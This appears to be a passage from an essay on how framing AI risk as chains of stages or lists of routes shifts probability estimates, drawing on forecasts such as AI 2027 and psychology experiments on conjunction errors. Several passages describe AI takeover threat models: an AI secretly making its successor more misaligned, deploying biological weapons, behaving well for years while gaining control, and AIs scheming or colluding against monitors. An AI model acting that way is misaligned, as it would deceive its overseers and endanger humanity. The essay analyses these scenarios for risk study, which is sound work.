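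The slogan test can show that an argument is simple, but not that it is sound. "House prices never fall" fits on a T-shirt, but it is false. One commenter replied to the slogan about brain volume that bottlenose dolphins have brains about as big as ours and twice as big as those of other dolphins, yet aren't much more powerful than other dolphins. Another complained that Yudkowsky kept treating arguments that an explosion was possible as if they showed it was inevitable. All three slogans are about how fast an AI might improve, so someone could accept them all and still expect the AI to be friendly.

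### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between hard calls and easy calls about the future. Quirk quotes some of their examples. Nobody can trace every molecule of an ice cube dropped into hot water, but the cube will melt. If you play chess against the program Stockfish, you will lose, though you can't predict which moves will beat you. Yudkowsky and Soares think human extinction is an equally easy call if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods.

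The path is sometimes easier to predict than the end. Before a close election, anyone can predict that there will be debates, polls and a vote on a certain day, but nobody knows who will win. So we need to know why the result of a chess game is so predictable.

One reason is that chess players have an enormous record of past games. The Elo rating system uses such results to estimate how players will do against each other. If a player is rated d points below an opponent, the player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

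1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

A player rated 400 Elo points below an opponent has an expected score of about 0.09, which falls to 0.01 at a gap of 800 points and 1 in 100,000 at 2,000. There is no such record of contests between superintelligences and humanity. The closest comparison is the history of conflicts between people with unequal technology, and Yudkowsky and Soares compare our position to that of the Aztecs facing guns.

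In *Risks from AI and Charitable Giving*, Kruel offers an opposing comparison by imagining 100 leading scientists and military strategists sent back to ancient Rome with machine guns. He thinks the Romans would adapt and the visitors would run out of ammunition, because making modern weapons takes a whole industrial civilisation. Whether an AI would be more like the Spanish or the stranded scientists depends partly on how much industry people had already put under its control.

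A normal chess game also begins with equal forces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested unequal ones. He thought his chance of beating Stockfish in an ordinary game was roughly the chance of stumbling on a bug in its code. But when Stockfish started without its queen, he lost only one game out of ten. A large enough advantage in resources can therefore make up for an enormous difference in skill, and humanity would start with nearly all the power stations, factories and armies.

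But this advantage might not last. Stockfish has to start without its queen, while an AI could behave well for years as people gave it more and more to run. We also can't count on its mistakes to save us. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes positions where Stockfish mistakes a draw for a win, yet it can still easily beat any human player.

The most important difference is that a chess opponent is certainly trying to beat you, while a superintelligence may not be. The analogy is about who would win a conflict, and it gives no reason to expect one. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that a superintelligence would have goals that led it to fight humanity, and a 95 percent chance that it would win if it fought. The risk is then 38 percent. The chess analogy could help justify the 95 percent, but any argument for the 40 percent has to come from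 what we know about training AI.

Quirk himself agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less convinced that it would decide to. He doesn't think the exact probability matters much, because in his view nobody should build one whether the risk is 10, 50 or 90 percent.

Even easy calls are sometimes wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves mention Vesna Vulović, who survived a 1972 plane crash that anyone would have expected to kill her.

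### The reverse multiple-stage fallacy

Saying that many paths lead to catastrophe avoids relying on one unlikely story, but it can lead to the reverse multiple-stage fallacy. Someone commits this fallacy by listing many routes to an event and giving each a modest probability that is still too high, which produces a large total.

Suppose a cautious forecaster never assigns less than 5 percent to anything that might conceivably happen. Twenty independent routes to an outcome then give it a total probability of at least 64 percent, and fifty give at least 92 percent, whatever the outcome is. If the right figure for each route were 0.5 percent, twenty routes would give only about 10 percent. People rarely write this calculation down. They more often say that the case for doom is disjunctive and leave the listener to imagine a large total, which makes the mistake harder to find.

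A sound list needs evidence for each route, and being unable to rule a route out is not enough. It also needs a separate probability estimate for anything all the routes require, because their combined probability can't be higher than that.

The forecaster also has to avoid counting the same future twice. One way is to make the routes exclusive, for example by sorting catastrophes according to what first made them irreversible. Another is to subtract the overlap:

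P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

If AI-designed weapons contribute to catastrophe in 10 of 100 futures, loss of control contributes in 12, and both contribute in 5, the total is 17 percent rather than 22, because adding 10 and 12 counts the 5 shared futures twice. With three routes, we subtract the overlap of each pair from the sum, then add back the futures in which all three occur, because subtracting the overlaps removes those futures completely.

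### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, is a good test of the charge because it is so detailed. In it, a series of AI agents help build their successors, until one secretly makes the next even more misaligned. In the darker of the two endings, the AI infects almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, calls the scenario "undeniably vivid" and compares parts of it to a thriller.

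AI 2027 seems to have been intended partly as a forecast and partly as a provocation. *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* criticises its authors for presenting speculative fiction as a data-driven forecast, with "detailed research supporting these predictions". But Scott Alexander, one of its authors, said they wanted to be concrete enough that people would call it totally wrong and write their own version. Lunt quotes this remark in *My AI Predictions for 2027* and then does both.

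A forecast can be someone's best guess and still be improbable. The most likely score in a football match might be 1–1, with a chance of about one in eight. A forecaster who has to name one score should choose it, but shouldn't expect to be right. In the same way, *AI 2027* could present its story as more likely than any other equally detailed one without implying that it is likely.

Critics of the scenario therefore need to specify which claim they dispute. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) argues that air filtering, ultraviolet light and automatic tests for disease could make such a clean victory much less realistic. Suppose AI takes over in 20 futures out of 100 and uses a disease in 8 of those 20. Perfect protection against disease would prevent at most 8 takeovers, and fewer if the AI could switch to another weapon. The objection would have a larger effect if defences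 of every kind were improving as fast as AI.

### Barak's bad futures

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, writes in his July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that he finds *AI 2027* much more realistic than the Sable story because it relies less on a sudden jump in ability. This preference isn't an example of the conjunction fallacy, since neither story is part of the other.

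But both stories depend on an AI that secretly pursues a long-term goal of its own, and Barak doubts that current models do this. He says their failures usually relate to the task they were given, such as following the letter of an instruction or breaking common-sense limits to get it done. If that remains true, people can use one AI to monitor another without the two conspiring. Barak can't rule out that more capable models will scheme, though he expects warning signs. If he is right, both stories become less likely, as do many that nobody has written yet.

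The essay also includes Barak's own scenarios, which he offers as examples. He assumes that the arrival of AGI has gone very badly for the United States or for humanity, and asks how that could have happened. His bad outcomes include some that fall short of extinction or permanent disempowerment, such as China becoming the dominant power. He describes five families of scenario: misuse, loss of control to AI, a few people seizing power, a shift of power towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" in which many problems combine. He says the families can overlap, so adding up their probabilities would count some futures more than once.

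Barak guesses that a hot mess is the most likely of the five. As an example, he imagines that job losses turn the public against AI and slow the construction of data centres. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, the US government restricts new models, China starts a secret project, and one side strikes first while it thinks it is ahead.

That exact sequence is very improbable, but the category is much wider. Barak calls it a "catch-all", and it covers any combination of problems that ends badly without a single main cause. Someone who had fallen for a vivid story would be more likely to choose one of the specific disasters.

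Barak's guess is also conditional on things going badly. If there were a 20 percent chance of a very bad outcome, and half of those outcomes were hot messes, the chance of a hot mess would be 10 percent. He gives no such figures, but he thinks the coming years will more likely than not be very good for humanity.

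## How well do people judge combined probabilities?

Both fallacy charges rest partly on psychological claims, either that people tend to believe detailed stories too readily or that they tend to multiply probabilities that are too low. Psychologists have studied such mistakes for more than fifty years, but mostly with marbles, spinners and short descriptions rather than forecasts about AI.

### Seven red marbles in a row

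Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose between a bet on a single event and a bet on a combination of events. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, give these examples:

| To win, the player must | True chance |
|---|---|
| Draw a red marble from a bag that is half red | 50% |
| Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90 percent red, putting the marble back each time | 48% |
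| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10 percent red, again putting it back | 52% |

Most people preferred betting on seven reds in a row to betting on the single draw, and preferred the single draw to betting on at least one red in seven. Both times they chose the bet they were less likely to win. They overestimated the probability of the AND statement and underestimated the probability of the OR statement.

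By De Morgan's laws, overestimating a conjunction and underestimating a disjunction are the same mistake. Someone who overestimates the chance of drawing seven reds in a row from the mostly red bag will underestimate the chance of drawing at least one white from it, which equals the chance of drawing at least one red from the mostly white bag.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the mistake by anchoring, in which people start from one number, here the 90 or 10 percent chance of a single draw, and adjust it too little. In another experiment, high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1 gave a median answer of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed from there.

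The marble bets show the direction of the error but not its size. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked participants to estimate probabilities. Most saw sets of three spinners and estimated the chance that all three arrows would stop in the black section. They judged single spinners fairly well. But a combination can't be more likely than its least likely part, and only 22 percent of participants always followed this rule. When the true chance was 0.2 percent, even those who mostly followed it gave an average estimate of at least 1 percent.

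Fischhoff also asked for the chance that at least one of twelve such sets would come up all black. People's answers were too low given their own estimates for the separate sets. Imagining a $100 prize didn't consistently change the estimates, so wishful thinking probably wasn't the cause.

### Linda and the forecasters

In their 1983 experiments, Tversky and Kahneman described a person instead of marbles or spinners. Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85 percent of the students chose it. Tversky and Kahneman think the students judged how well each answer fitted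 the description instead of how probable it was.

The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman tried the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". In a new group, 57 percent still rated the feminist bank teller as more likely. When they asked people which statement they would bet on to win $10, 56 percent chose the feminist bank teller. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36 percent made the mistake. Wording and training therefore affect how many people make the mistake, but they don't fully explain it.

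The experiment most relevant to AI took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Their average was 0.14 percent. Another group estimated the chance that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. Their average was 0.47 percent, more than three times as high, even though an invasion was only one way relations could break down.

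No forecaster saw both versions, so none of them contradicted themselves. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which was further from the truth. People who read the detailed version may have overestimated the probability because it told a good story, or people who read the bare version may have failed to think of a reason for a break in relations. Similarly, someone who has just read *AI 2027* might give catastrophe a higher probability than someone who has only heard the question, and it wouldn't be clear which of them was closer to the truth.

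Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, but warn against using them as the main tool for estimating probabilities. They think scenarios bias people towards outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps, and away from equally probable outcomes that can happen in many ways, each of them unlikely. If so, stories about AI might draw attention to a single well-planned takeover and away from something like Barak's "hot mess".

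### Averaging instead of multiplying

*The Probabilities of Unique Events* (Khemlani, Lotstein and Johnson-Laird, 2012) asked 39 people about real possibilities, which avoids the possible objection that Linda is an invented person in a puzzle designed to mislead. On average, participants gave a 39 percent chance that terrorists would use a nuclear weapon within ten years, a 27 percent chance that terrorism would decrease substantially in that time, and a 26 percent chance of both. Together, these averages imply that if terrorism decreases substantially, terrorists will almost certainly also use a nuclear weapon.

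Khemlani and colleagues counted a set of answers as incoherent if it implied a negative probability for some combination of events. Suppose someone gives one event 70 percent, another 75 percent, and both together 40 percent. The chance of at least one is then 70 + 75 − 40, or 105 percent, which leaves −5 percent for neither. Participants gave incoherent answers on 56 percent of trials. The rate was 62 percent when they estimated the combination first and 51 percent when they estimated the separate events first.

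People often seemed to average the two probabilities. On 28 percent of trials they came close to multiplying them, which is coherent but was the wrong method here because the researchers had chosen events that affected each other.

Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, tested a more exact version of the averaging idea, in which the less likely part gets more weight:

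estimate for A and B = 0.8 × the lower probability + 0.2 × the higher.

If 50 percent of the marbles in one box and 80 percent in another are black, the weighted-average formula gives a 56 percent chance of drawing a black marble from both, but the true chance is 40 percent. A weighted average is never lower than the smallest of the probabilities being averaged, so people who use one will consistently overestimate the probability of conjunctions.

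In their first experiment, 29 students watched a computer draw marbles from five boxes and then estimated the chances of pairs of draws. They overestimated by an average of 18 percentage points. After watching the same number of draws again, they were better at telling which pairs were more likely, but they still overestimated by 17 points, so more experience with single draws had not taught them to combine the probabilities correctly.

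In the second experiment, half of the 41 students could see their earlier estimates for each box while they judged the pairs. These students overestimated the pairs' probabilities by 8 points on average, compared with 20 for the others. But in the final round, 6 of the 20 students with this aid rated a pair as more likely than one of its parts more than 90 percent of the time, while 8 did so less than 10 percent of the time. Writing down the probability of each stage may help forecasters, but only if they know how to combine the probabilities.

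These errors may have no single explanation. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, concluded that people use different strategies in different situations, all of which lead them to overestimate.

### Good reasoning with a noisy memory

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, have a more flattering explanation. They suggest that people follow the rules of probability but make random errors along the way. In their model, someone estimates how likely an event is by counting remembered cases in which it happened, and has a small chance d of misreading each case. If the true probability is p, the average estimate is

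p + d − 2dp.

Suppose d is 5 percent. An event with a true probability of 95 percent then gets an average estimate of 90.5 percent, because there are many more cases to miss than to count by mistake. An event with a true probability of 1 percent gets 5.9 percent for the opposite reason. At 50 percent, the average estimate equals the true probability. Random errors therefore pull estimates towards 50 percent instead of cancelling out.

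In the model, random errors can also sometimes lead a sensible person to rate a conjunction as more likely than one of its parts, if the true probabilities are close together. In the simplest version of the model, this can't happen more than half the time, but the rate in the Linda experiment was 85 percent. However, Costello and Watts point out that better-controlled experiments usually find rates between 10 and 50 percent.

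Costello and Watts's best evidence comes from people's estimates of the probability of A, of B, of both, and of at least one. Each kind of estimate was biased, but when combined they fitted the rule P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) = P(A or B) very closely on average. That would be a surprising coincidence if people were just using rough shortcuts.

Other findings count against the model. If noise caused the errors, people whose estimates varied more should make more of them, but Nilsson and colleagues found almost no connection. The simplest version also can't explain why a group's average estimate for a conjunction is sometimes higher than its average for one of the parts. This happened when Khemlani and colleagues asked how likely the United States was to adopt open borders (15 percent), make English its official language (46 percent), and do both (26 percent). A version with more noise in judgments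 about conjunctions might explain it.

A pull towards the middle, whatever its cause, would distort probabilities combined from long lists. Ten independent stages with a true probability of 95 percent each have a 60 percent chance of all happening. If a forecaster gives each stage 90.5 percent, the product is only 37 percent. Ten routes that can't happen together, each with a true probability of 1 percent, add up to 10 percent. If the forecaster gives each route 5.9 percent, the total is 59 percent, although the same model predicts that a forecaster asked directly for the total would say only about 14 percent.

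The same tendency could therefore produce both the multiple-stage fallacy and its reverse. Experiments support the claim about routes. When people estimate the probabilities of several mutually exclusive possibilities, the sum is usually higher than their estimate for the whole, and the gap grows with the number of possibilities. The effect on stages depends on their true probabilities. People would overestimate stages with probabilities below 50 percent, so the product would also be too high.

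### Branches that nobody misses

In those experiments, people had a complete list of the parts. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when a list is incomplete. Their diagram of reasons a car might fail to start had six main branches, including the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, and a seventh labelled "all other problems". Participants estimated how many out of every 100 failures each branch caused.

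Some participants saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief such as vandalism. They should have moved the failures from those branches into "all other problems". Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, give the results for students and for professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average:

| Share of failures given to "all other problems" | Full diagram | Three branches missing | What it should have been |
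|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 8% | 14% | 47% |
| Mechanics | 6% | 22% | 44% |

The mechanics did better than the students but still made up less than half of the difference. In another experiment, people who saw an incomplete diagram also gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start.

Trust in the diagram may be part of the explanation. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *WHERE IS THE FAULT IN FAULT-TREES*, consider this possibility, along with people's difficulty in thinking of the missing causes and uncertainty about what belongs under "other". People can reasonably assume that an expert who draws a diagram has included the main causes, but nobody has enough experience of AI catastrophes to know what those are.

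People who read only about the stages of an AI takeover may therefore underestimate the chance of misuse or a gradual loss of control, even if the list ends with "other". More detail can also distort estimates. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a branch more importance when it was presented as two. Listing loss of control as five routes and misuse as one might therefore make loss of control seem more likely.

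### Does splitting a forecast make it more accurate?

If people are bad at combining probabilities in their heads, they could instead estimate each part and calculate the result. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) reanalysed two published studies of this method, in which people split a problem into factors and multiplied their estimates. The method improved accuracy on nine problems where the answer was extreme and very uncertain, but it was no more accurate than a direct guess on six other problems.

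Splitting an estimate into parts makes sense for quantities. Few people can guess how many nappies a country uses in a year, but many could estimate the number of babies and the number of nappies each one needs. This applies less to forecasts about AI, because the chance that people would stop a misaligned system is no more familiar than the chance of catastrophe. Splitting may help more when the probability is very small, since people find it hard to tell a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in 100,000 risk by intuition.

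There is less evidence on splitting probability forecasts. One experiment with untrained forecasters compared direct forecasts of compound events with forecasts the researchers calculated from the forecasters' separate and conditional probabilities. The calculated forecasts were no better. This counts against the idea that splitting reliably helps, but it doesn't show that splitting makes forecasts worse.

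The accuracy of a combined estimate depends largely on whether errors in its parts cancel out. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives a formula for how random errors in the parts carry over to the final estimate. Suppose, for example, that a forecaster multiplies the probabilities of five stages, and each figure is typically about 10 percent too high or too low, at random. Some of the errors cancel, and the product is typically off by about 22 percent. But if all five figures are 10 percent too low, the product is 41 percent too low. A forecaster who is generally too optimistic or too pessimistic about AI will make errors in the same direction across the stages.

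### What the experiments mean for the two framings

People usually overestimate the probability of a conjunction when they judge it as a whole. The experiments showing this don't refute the charge that multiplying stages gives answers that are too low, because that charge is about people who judge each stage separately and then multiply.

The same person can make both mistakes. Suppose five events must happen, each with an 80 percent chance if the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all five is 33 percent. A forecaster who considers the whole story might start from 80 percent, adjust too little, and say 55 percent. If she takes the events one at a time, she might give each only 65 percent because she doesn't fully account for the earlier ones having happened, and her forecast for all five would be 12 percent. Splitting the forecast would then replace an overestimate with an underestimate.

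Neither side can use the bias against the other without first showing which outcome is the conjunction. Ruth describes catastrophe as a conjunction and Omar describes survival as one, so each would tend to overrate that outcome if they judged it as a whole. If they instead judged their stages and hurdles one at a time and set the probabilities too low, each would underrate it.

In their 1974 paper, Tversky and Kahneman warned that people are too optimistic about plans that need every step to succeed, and an AI trying to take over would need such a plan. They also warned that people underestimate the risk of failure in complex systems such as nuclear reactors, which can fail because of one faulty component. Humanity's defences against AI may be such a system, but only if Omar is right that every safeguard has to work.

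## How far does the framing move the estimate?

Someone who multiplies correctly can still get a very different answer by changing each item on a list a little, because the differences compound:

| List | Chance of each item | Combined chance |
|---|---|---|
| Ten stages, all necessary | 95% | 60% |
| Ten stages, all necessary | 80% | 11% |
| Ten stages, all necessary | 60% | 0.6% |
| Ten independent routes, any one enough | 2% | 18% |
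| Ten independent routes, any one enough | 10% | 65% |

Suppose an event requires ten stages, and Ruth gives each stage 60 percent while Omar gives each 95 percent. Both think every stage is more likely than not, but Omar's estimate for the event is about 100 times Ruth's (60 percent compared with 0.6 percent). Ruth's estimate that the event won't happen is only about 2.5 times Omar's (99.4 percent compared with 40 percent).

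With middling probabilities like these, writing an outcome as a conjunction can lower its estimated probability by orders of magnitude, while the estimate for the opposite outcome only moves closer to 100 percent.

Mixed lists fall in between. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), doom requires transformative AI and then an AI takeover, and the AI that takes over must be misaligned, resist correction, or both. If each of these four conditions has a probability of 50 percent, the risk is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 19 percent. It would be 6 percent if all four were necessary and 94 percent if any one were enough.

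### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) describe four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful (a "technical plateau"). Humanity might ban the research (a "cultural plateau"). Extremely powerful AI might have goals that don't lead it to destroy humanity. Or people might reliably detect and disable any system with destructive goals.

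If there are no other ways to survive, catastrophe requires four failures. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to control their own destiny. They calculate the risk for several imaginary forecasters, who estimate each protection's chance of working if the earlier ones have failed:

| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Pessimist | "Alignment fan" | "Cultural plateau fan" |
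|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| **Risk of destruction** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 66% | 22% | 48% |

The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, but the optimist's chance of survival is only about three times the pessimist's (99.99 percent compared with 34 percent). Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly write that the optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely.

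People often multiply the probabilities of stages to argue that the risk is small, but Cappelen and colleagues do it to argue that the risk is significant, at least 5 percent or so. They think every protection faces serious problems, so nobody should give all four a 90 percent chance of working. To get the risk down to 5 percent, even someone who sees an 80 percent chance of a plateau needs a 75 percent chance that alignment or oversight will work.

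Kate Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, observes that debates about AI risk usually start from the assumption that humanity survives, while this argument starts from the assumption that humanity is destroyed and then considers how that could be avoided. The argument therefore combines Omar's starting point with Ruth's arithmetic.

However, the 5 percent threshold is easy to cross. The risk is 6.25 percent if each of the four protections has a 50 percent chance of working, but 2.6 percent if each has a 60 percent chance. Adelstein also got 2.6 percent, from a similar list of five protections.

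The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the list may omit some ways to survive. Aligned AI systems might keep misaligned ones in check, for instance. In reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a possible fifth protection and agree in principle that their method gives an upper bound on the risk. If the fifth protection has an even chance of working when the others fail, the moderate optimist's risk falls to 3.1 percent.

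They doubt that the missing possibilities matter much. They compare their method to listing the obvious reasons a friend might skip a party, since the friend is unlikely to stay away for any other reason. But we can list those reasons because we have seen friends miss parties, and we have no such experience of civilisations surviving superintelligence.

The estimate also depends on the time frame. Cappelen and colleagues look a few thousand years ahead, so oversight has to keep working for all that time. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each year, independently, it has a 26 percent chance of failing within 3,000 years. At 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance is 95 percent. Catastrophe is a conjunction in their model, but the failure of oversight is a disjunction, because one failure in any year could be enough. The long time frame also makes their results hard to compare with Carlsmith's,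 which stop at 2070.

Some of the dispute is about AI itself, and the two sides would still disagree about alignment if they wrote the risk as a list of hurdles. Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, argues that conflicting goals and a desire for power needn't lead to destruction, since countries have both and don't inevitably destroy each other. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries can deter one another because their strength is comparable, while humanity might be unable to deter a far more powerful AI. If Svarc persuaded the moderate optimist to give alignment a 90 percent chance instead of 50, the risk would fall from 6.25 to 1.25 percent.

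### Does an extra step change the answer?

*What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, which Michael Nielsen wrote around 2011, tried to work out which estimates a reasonable person could defend. Nielsen described the Singularity in three steps. People build computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years, those computers rapidly and repeatedly make themselves more intelligent, and this transforms the world beyond recognition. Such a transformation need not be a catastrophe, but the arithmetic is the same.

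Nielsen thought a reasonable person could give each of the first two steps anything from 10 to 90 percent, and the last anything from 20 to 90 percent, assuming the earlier steps. He thought anyone outside those limits was probably overconfident, because nobody understood intelligence well enough to be so sure. Multiplying the limits gives a range from 0.2 percent to just over 70 percent. With narrower limits for a more moderate person, he got roughly 1 to 50 percent.

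An anonymous commenter objected that the answer depended on how many steps Nielsen had chosen. Suppose we split the last step in two and allow 20 to 90 percent for each half. Together the two halves range from 4 to 81 percent, and the overall range becomes 0.04 to 66 percent. The split lowers the bottom of the overall range by four-fifths and the top by only a tenth, although nothing about the world has changed.

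Nielsen replied that the probability of a step equals the product of the probabilities of its parts, so splitting it changes nothing. This is true, but the commenter was objecting to the limits placed on each step's probability. If 10 percent is the lowest reasonable probability for a step, and we divide the step into three equally likely parts, the lowest reasonable probability for each part is about 46 percent, so the same limits can't be right for both the whole step and its parts.

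Nielsen then used this to test the commenter's own extra steps, such as people allowing the computers to operate freely. If four such steps each had a 50 percent chance, there would be a more than 93 percent chance that people would build these machines and then keep them locked away. He thought that was absurd, because hardly any important technology has stayed locked away for long. He concluded that the 50 percent figures were too low.

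### Ten steps to less than 1 percent

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten conditional probabilities in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* and got 0.4 percent. They defined transformative AGI strictly, as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work at no more than human cost. Superhuman AI that was too expensive, or cheap AI with uneven abilities, would not count.

| Step | Their estimate | Position in December 2026 |
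|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent good enough algorithms | 60% | Looks too low |
| AI can learn new tasks fast enough | 40% | Looks too low for computer work, open for physical work |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | Looks too low for computer work, open for physical work |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | Open |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | Open |
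| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | No derailment so far |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% | No derailment so far |
| War does not derail it | 70% | No derailment so far |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | No derailment so far |
| A severe depression does not derail it | 95% | No derailment so far |

The main evidence against the software estimates is that AI models can complete increasingly long software tasks half the time, with the length now as much as 27 hours. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it clear that nobody yet had the algorithms for AGI, and they doubted that AI could get enough practice in the real world. Lack of practice has turned out to be a much smaller obstacle for programming, where a computer can often check the answer. It may still be serious for physical work such as their example of teaching children to swim, which an AI can't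 safely learn by making thousands of mistakes.

The cost estimate relied partly on how much computing is needed to match a human brain. A critic in the comments calculated that, by this measure, the 2020 language model GPT-3 should behave like a brain with about 1,000 neurons. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders said they didn't believe that. But it's hard to see how today's public models could do a day's skilled programming if matching a person took as much computing as they assumed.

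Correcting these three figures could raise the final estimate to 10 percent at most, because the probabilities for the other seven steps multiply to 10 percent. The last five alone imply a 62 percent chance that regulation, AI-caused delay, war, a pandemic or a depression will derail progress by 2043. A reader who finds each of those five figures reasonable may still find 62 percent much too high.

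The critic called the whole forecast "unnecessarily conjunctive", because great success in one area could make up for disappointment in another. Suppose a project succeeds if its total score on five independent tests is above average. Its chance of success is 50 percent, but someone who assumed it had to be above average on every test would estimate 3 percent.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that they had multiplied conditional probabilities. This accounts for dependence between the steps, but it doesn't show that every step is necessary. The critic later withdrew part of the objection after noticing that the cost estimate allowed for algorithms better than the brain's.

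In the same reply, they wrote that it was "precisely our uncertainty about the future" that made the product so small. They considered the critic more confident than they were, because the critic thought AGI algorithms and rapid self-improvement were very likely. But their uncertainty about ten steps had left them 99.6 percent sure that the steps would not all happen.

The forecast probability of AI that can do nearly every job isn't an upper limit on the risk of catastrophe, because an AI could be dangerous long before it can teach swimming or costs less than $25 an hour.

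### The same stages with different numbers

We can separate the effect of framing from real disagreement by keeping the list fixed and changing the forecaster. In 2021, Soares put his own figures into the three-stage version of Carlsmith's argument, as he describes in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*:

| Condition | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant AI is possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
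| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous but attractive ones | 35% | 95% |
| The dangerous systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| **All three** | 5% | 77% |

Soares's total is about 17 times Carlsmith's, although both used the same conjunctive list. Their disagreement about when AI will arrive accounts for a factor of only 1.3, compared with 2.7 for how difficult alignment is and nearly five for whether dangerous systems would cause a catastrophe. These are disagreements about AI and how people would respond to it.

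Soares then tried the six-stage version. He gave the stages 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 percent, which multiply to 69 percent. Doubling the number of stages lowered his answer by eight points. He thought both results were too low, partly because he had probably not updated enough on the earlier stages and partly because the list left out some catastrophes. A year later he put the risk above 90 percent, though without Carlsmith's 2070 deadline.

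Carlsmith's reviewers disagreed even more widely over the same six conditions. The philosopher David Thorstad gave a 0.1 percent chance that safe systems would be much harder to build and a 0.5 percent chance that misaligned systems would go on to disempower humanity, and his overall estimate was about 1 in 5 million. Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, gave those two conditions 75 and 95 percent, and his overall estimate was 65 percent.

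Kokotajlo's six figures actually multiply to 44 percent, so he evidently didn't treat the product as his final answer. He was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy.

Soares still thought the framing had affected Carlsmith's estimate. He pointed out that the habit of giving every stage a probability around 50 percent puts the risk of catastrophe at about 12.5 percent with three stages and 1.6 percent with six, and that Carlsmith's 5 percent lies between them. Rewriting the argument as a list of ways to survive doesn't correct for this habit, which then puts the chance of survival at 87.5 or 98.4 percent.

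Soares suggested writing survival as a conjunction too. In his example, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and the research culture takes alignment seriously and handles it well. Someone trying to be modest might give these conditions probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 percent, which multiply to a 22.5 percent chance of survival. He said these weren't his own numbers.

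In his replies, Carlsmith accepted that the example was useful but pointed out that humanity might survive without all three. For instance, a less competent research community might still solve an easy version of the problem. If there is a 50 percent chance that all three are necessary, and humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving if they aren't, the overall chance of survival is 51 percent instead of 22.5 percent.

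His own explanation for the gap between them was that he gave a substantial chance of "no" to many questions on which Soares was more than 90 percent sure of "yes", and these doubts added up. The disagreement is real, but a long list of stages magnifies it.

### Asking the same people in two ways

The most direct way to measure the effect of framing is to ask the same people to estimate the risk in different forms. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a 2022 forecasting contest, reports a survey that did part of this. It asked 42 people interested in AI risk for the chance that an out-of-control AGI would cause a catastrophe, assuming someone builds AGI. It also asked them about six stages based on Carlsmith's.

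| | Average direct estimate | Product of the average stage estimates |
|---|---|---|
| All 42 people | 23.2% | 18.7% |
| The 14 who called themselves experts, at least marginally | 39.1% | 29.6% |

Splitting the risk into stages lowered the estimate by about a fifth for the whole group and a quarter for the experts. Critics of staging would expect a decrease, but this one is small compared with the 17-fold gap between Carlsmith's and Soares's estimates.

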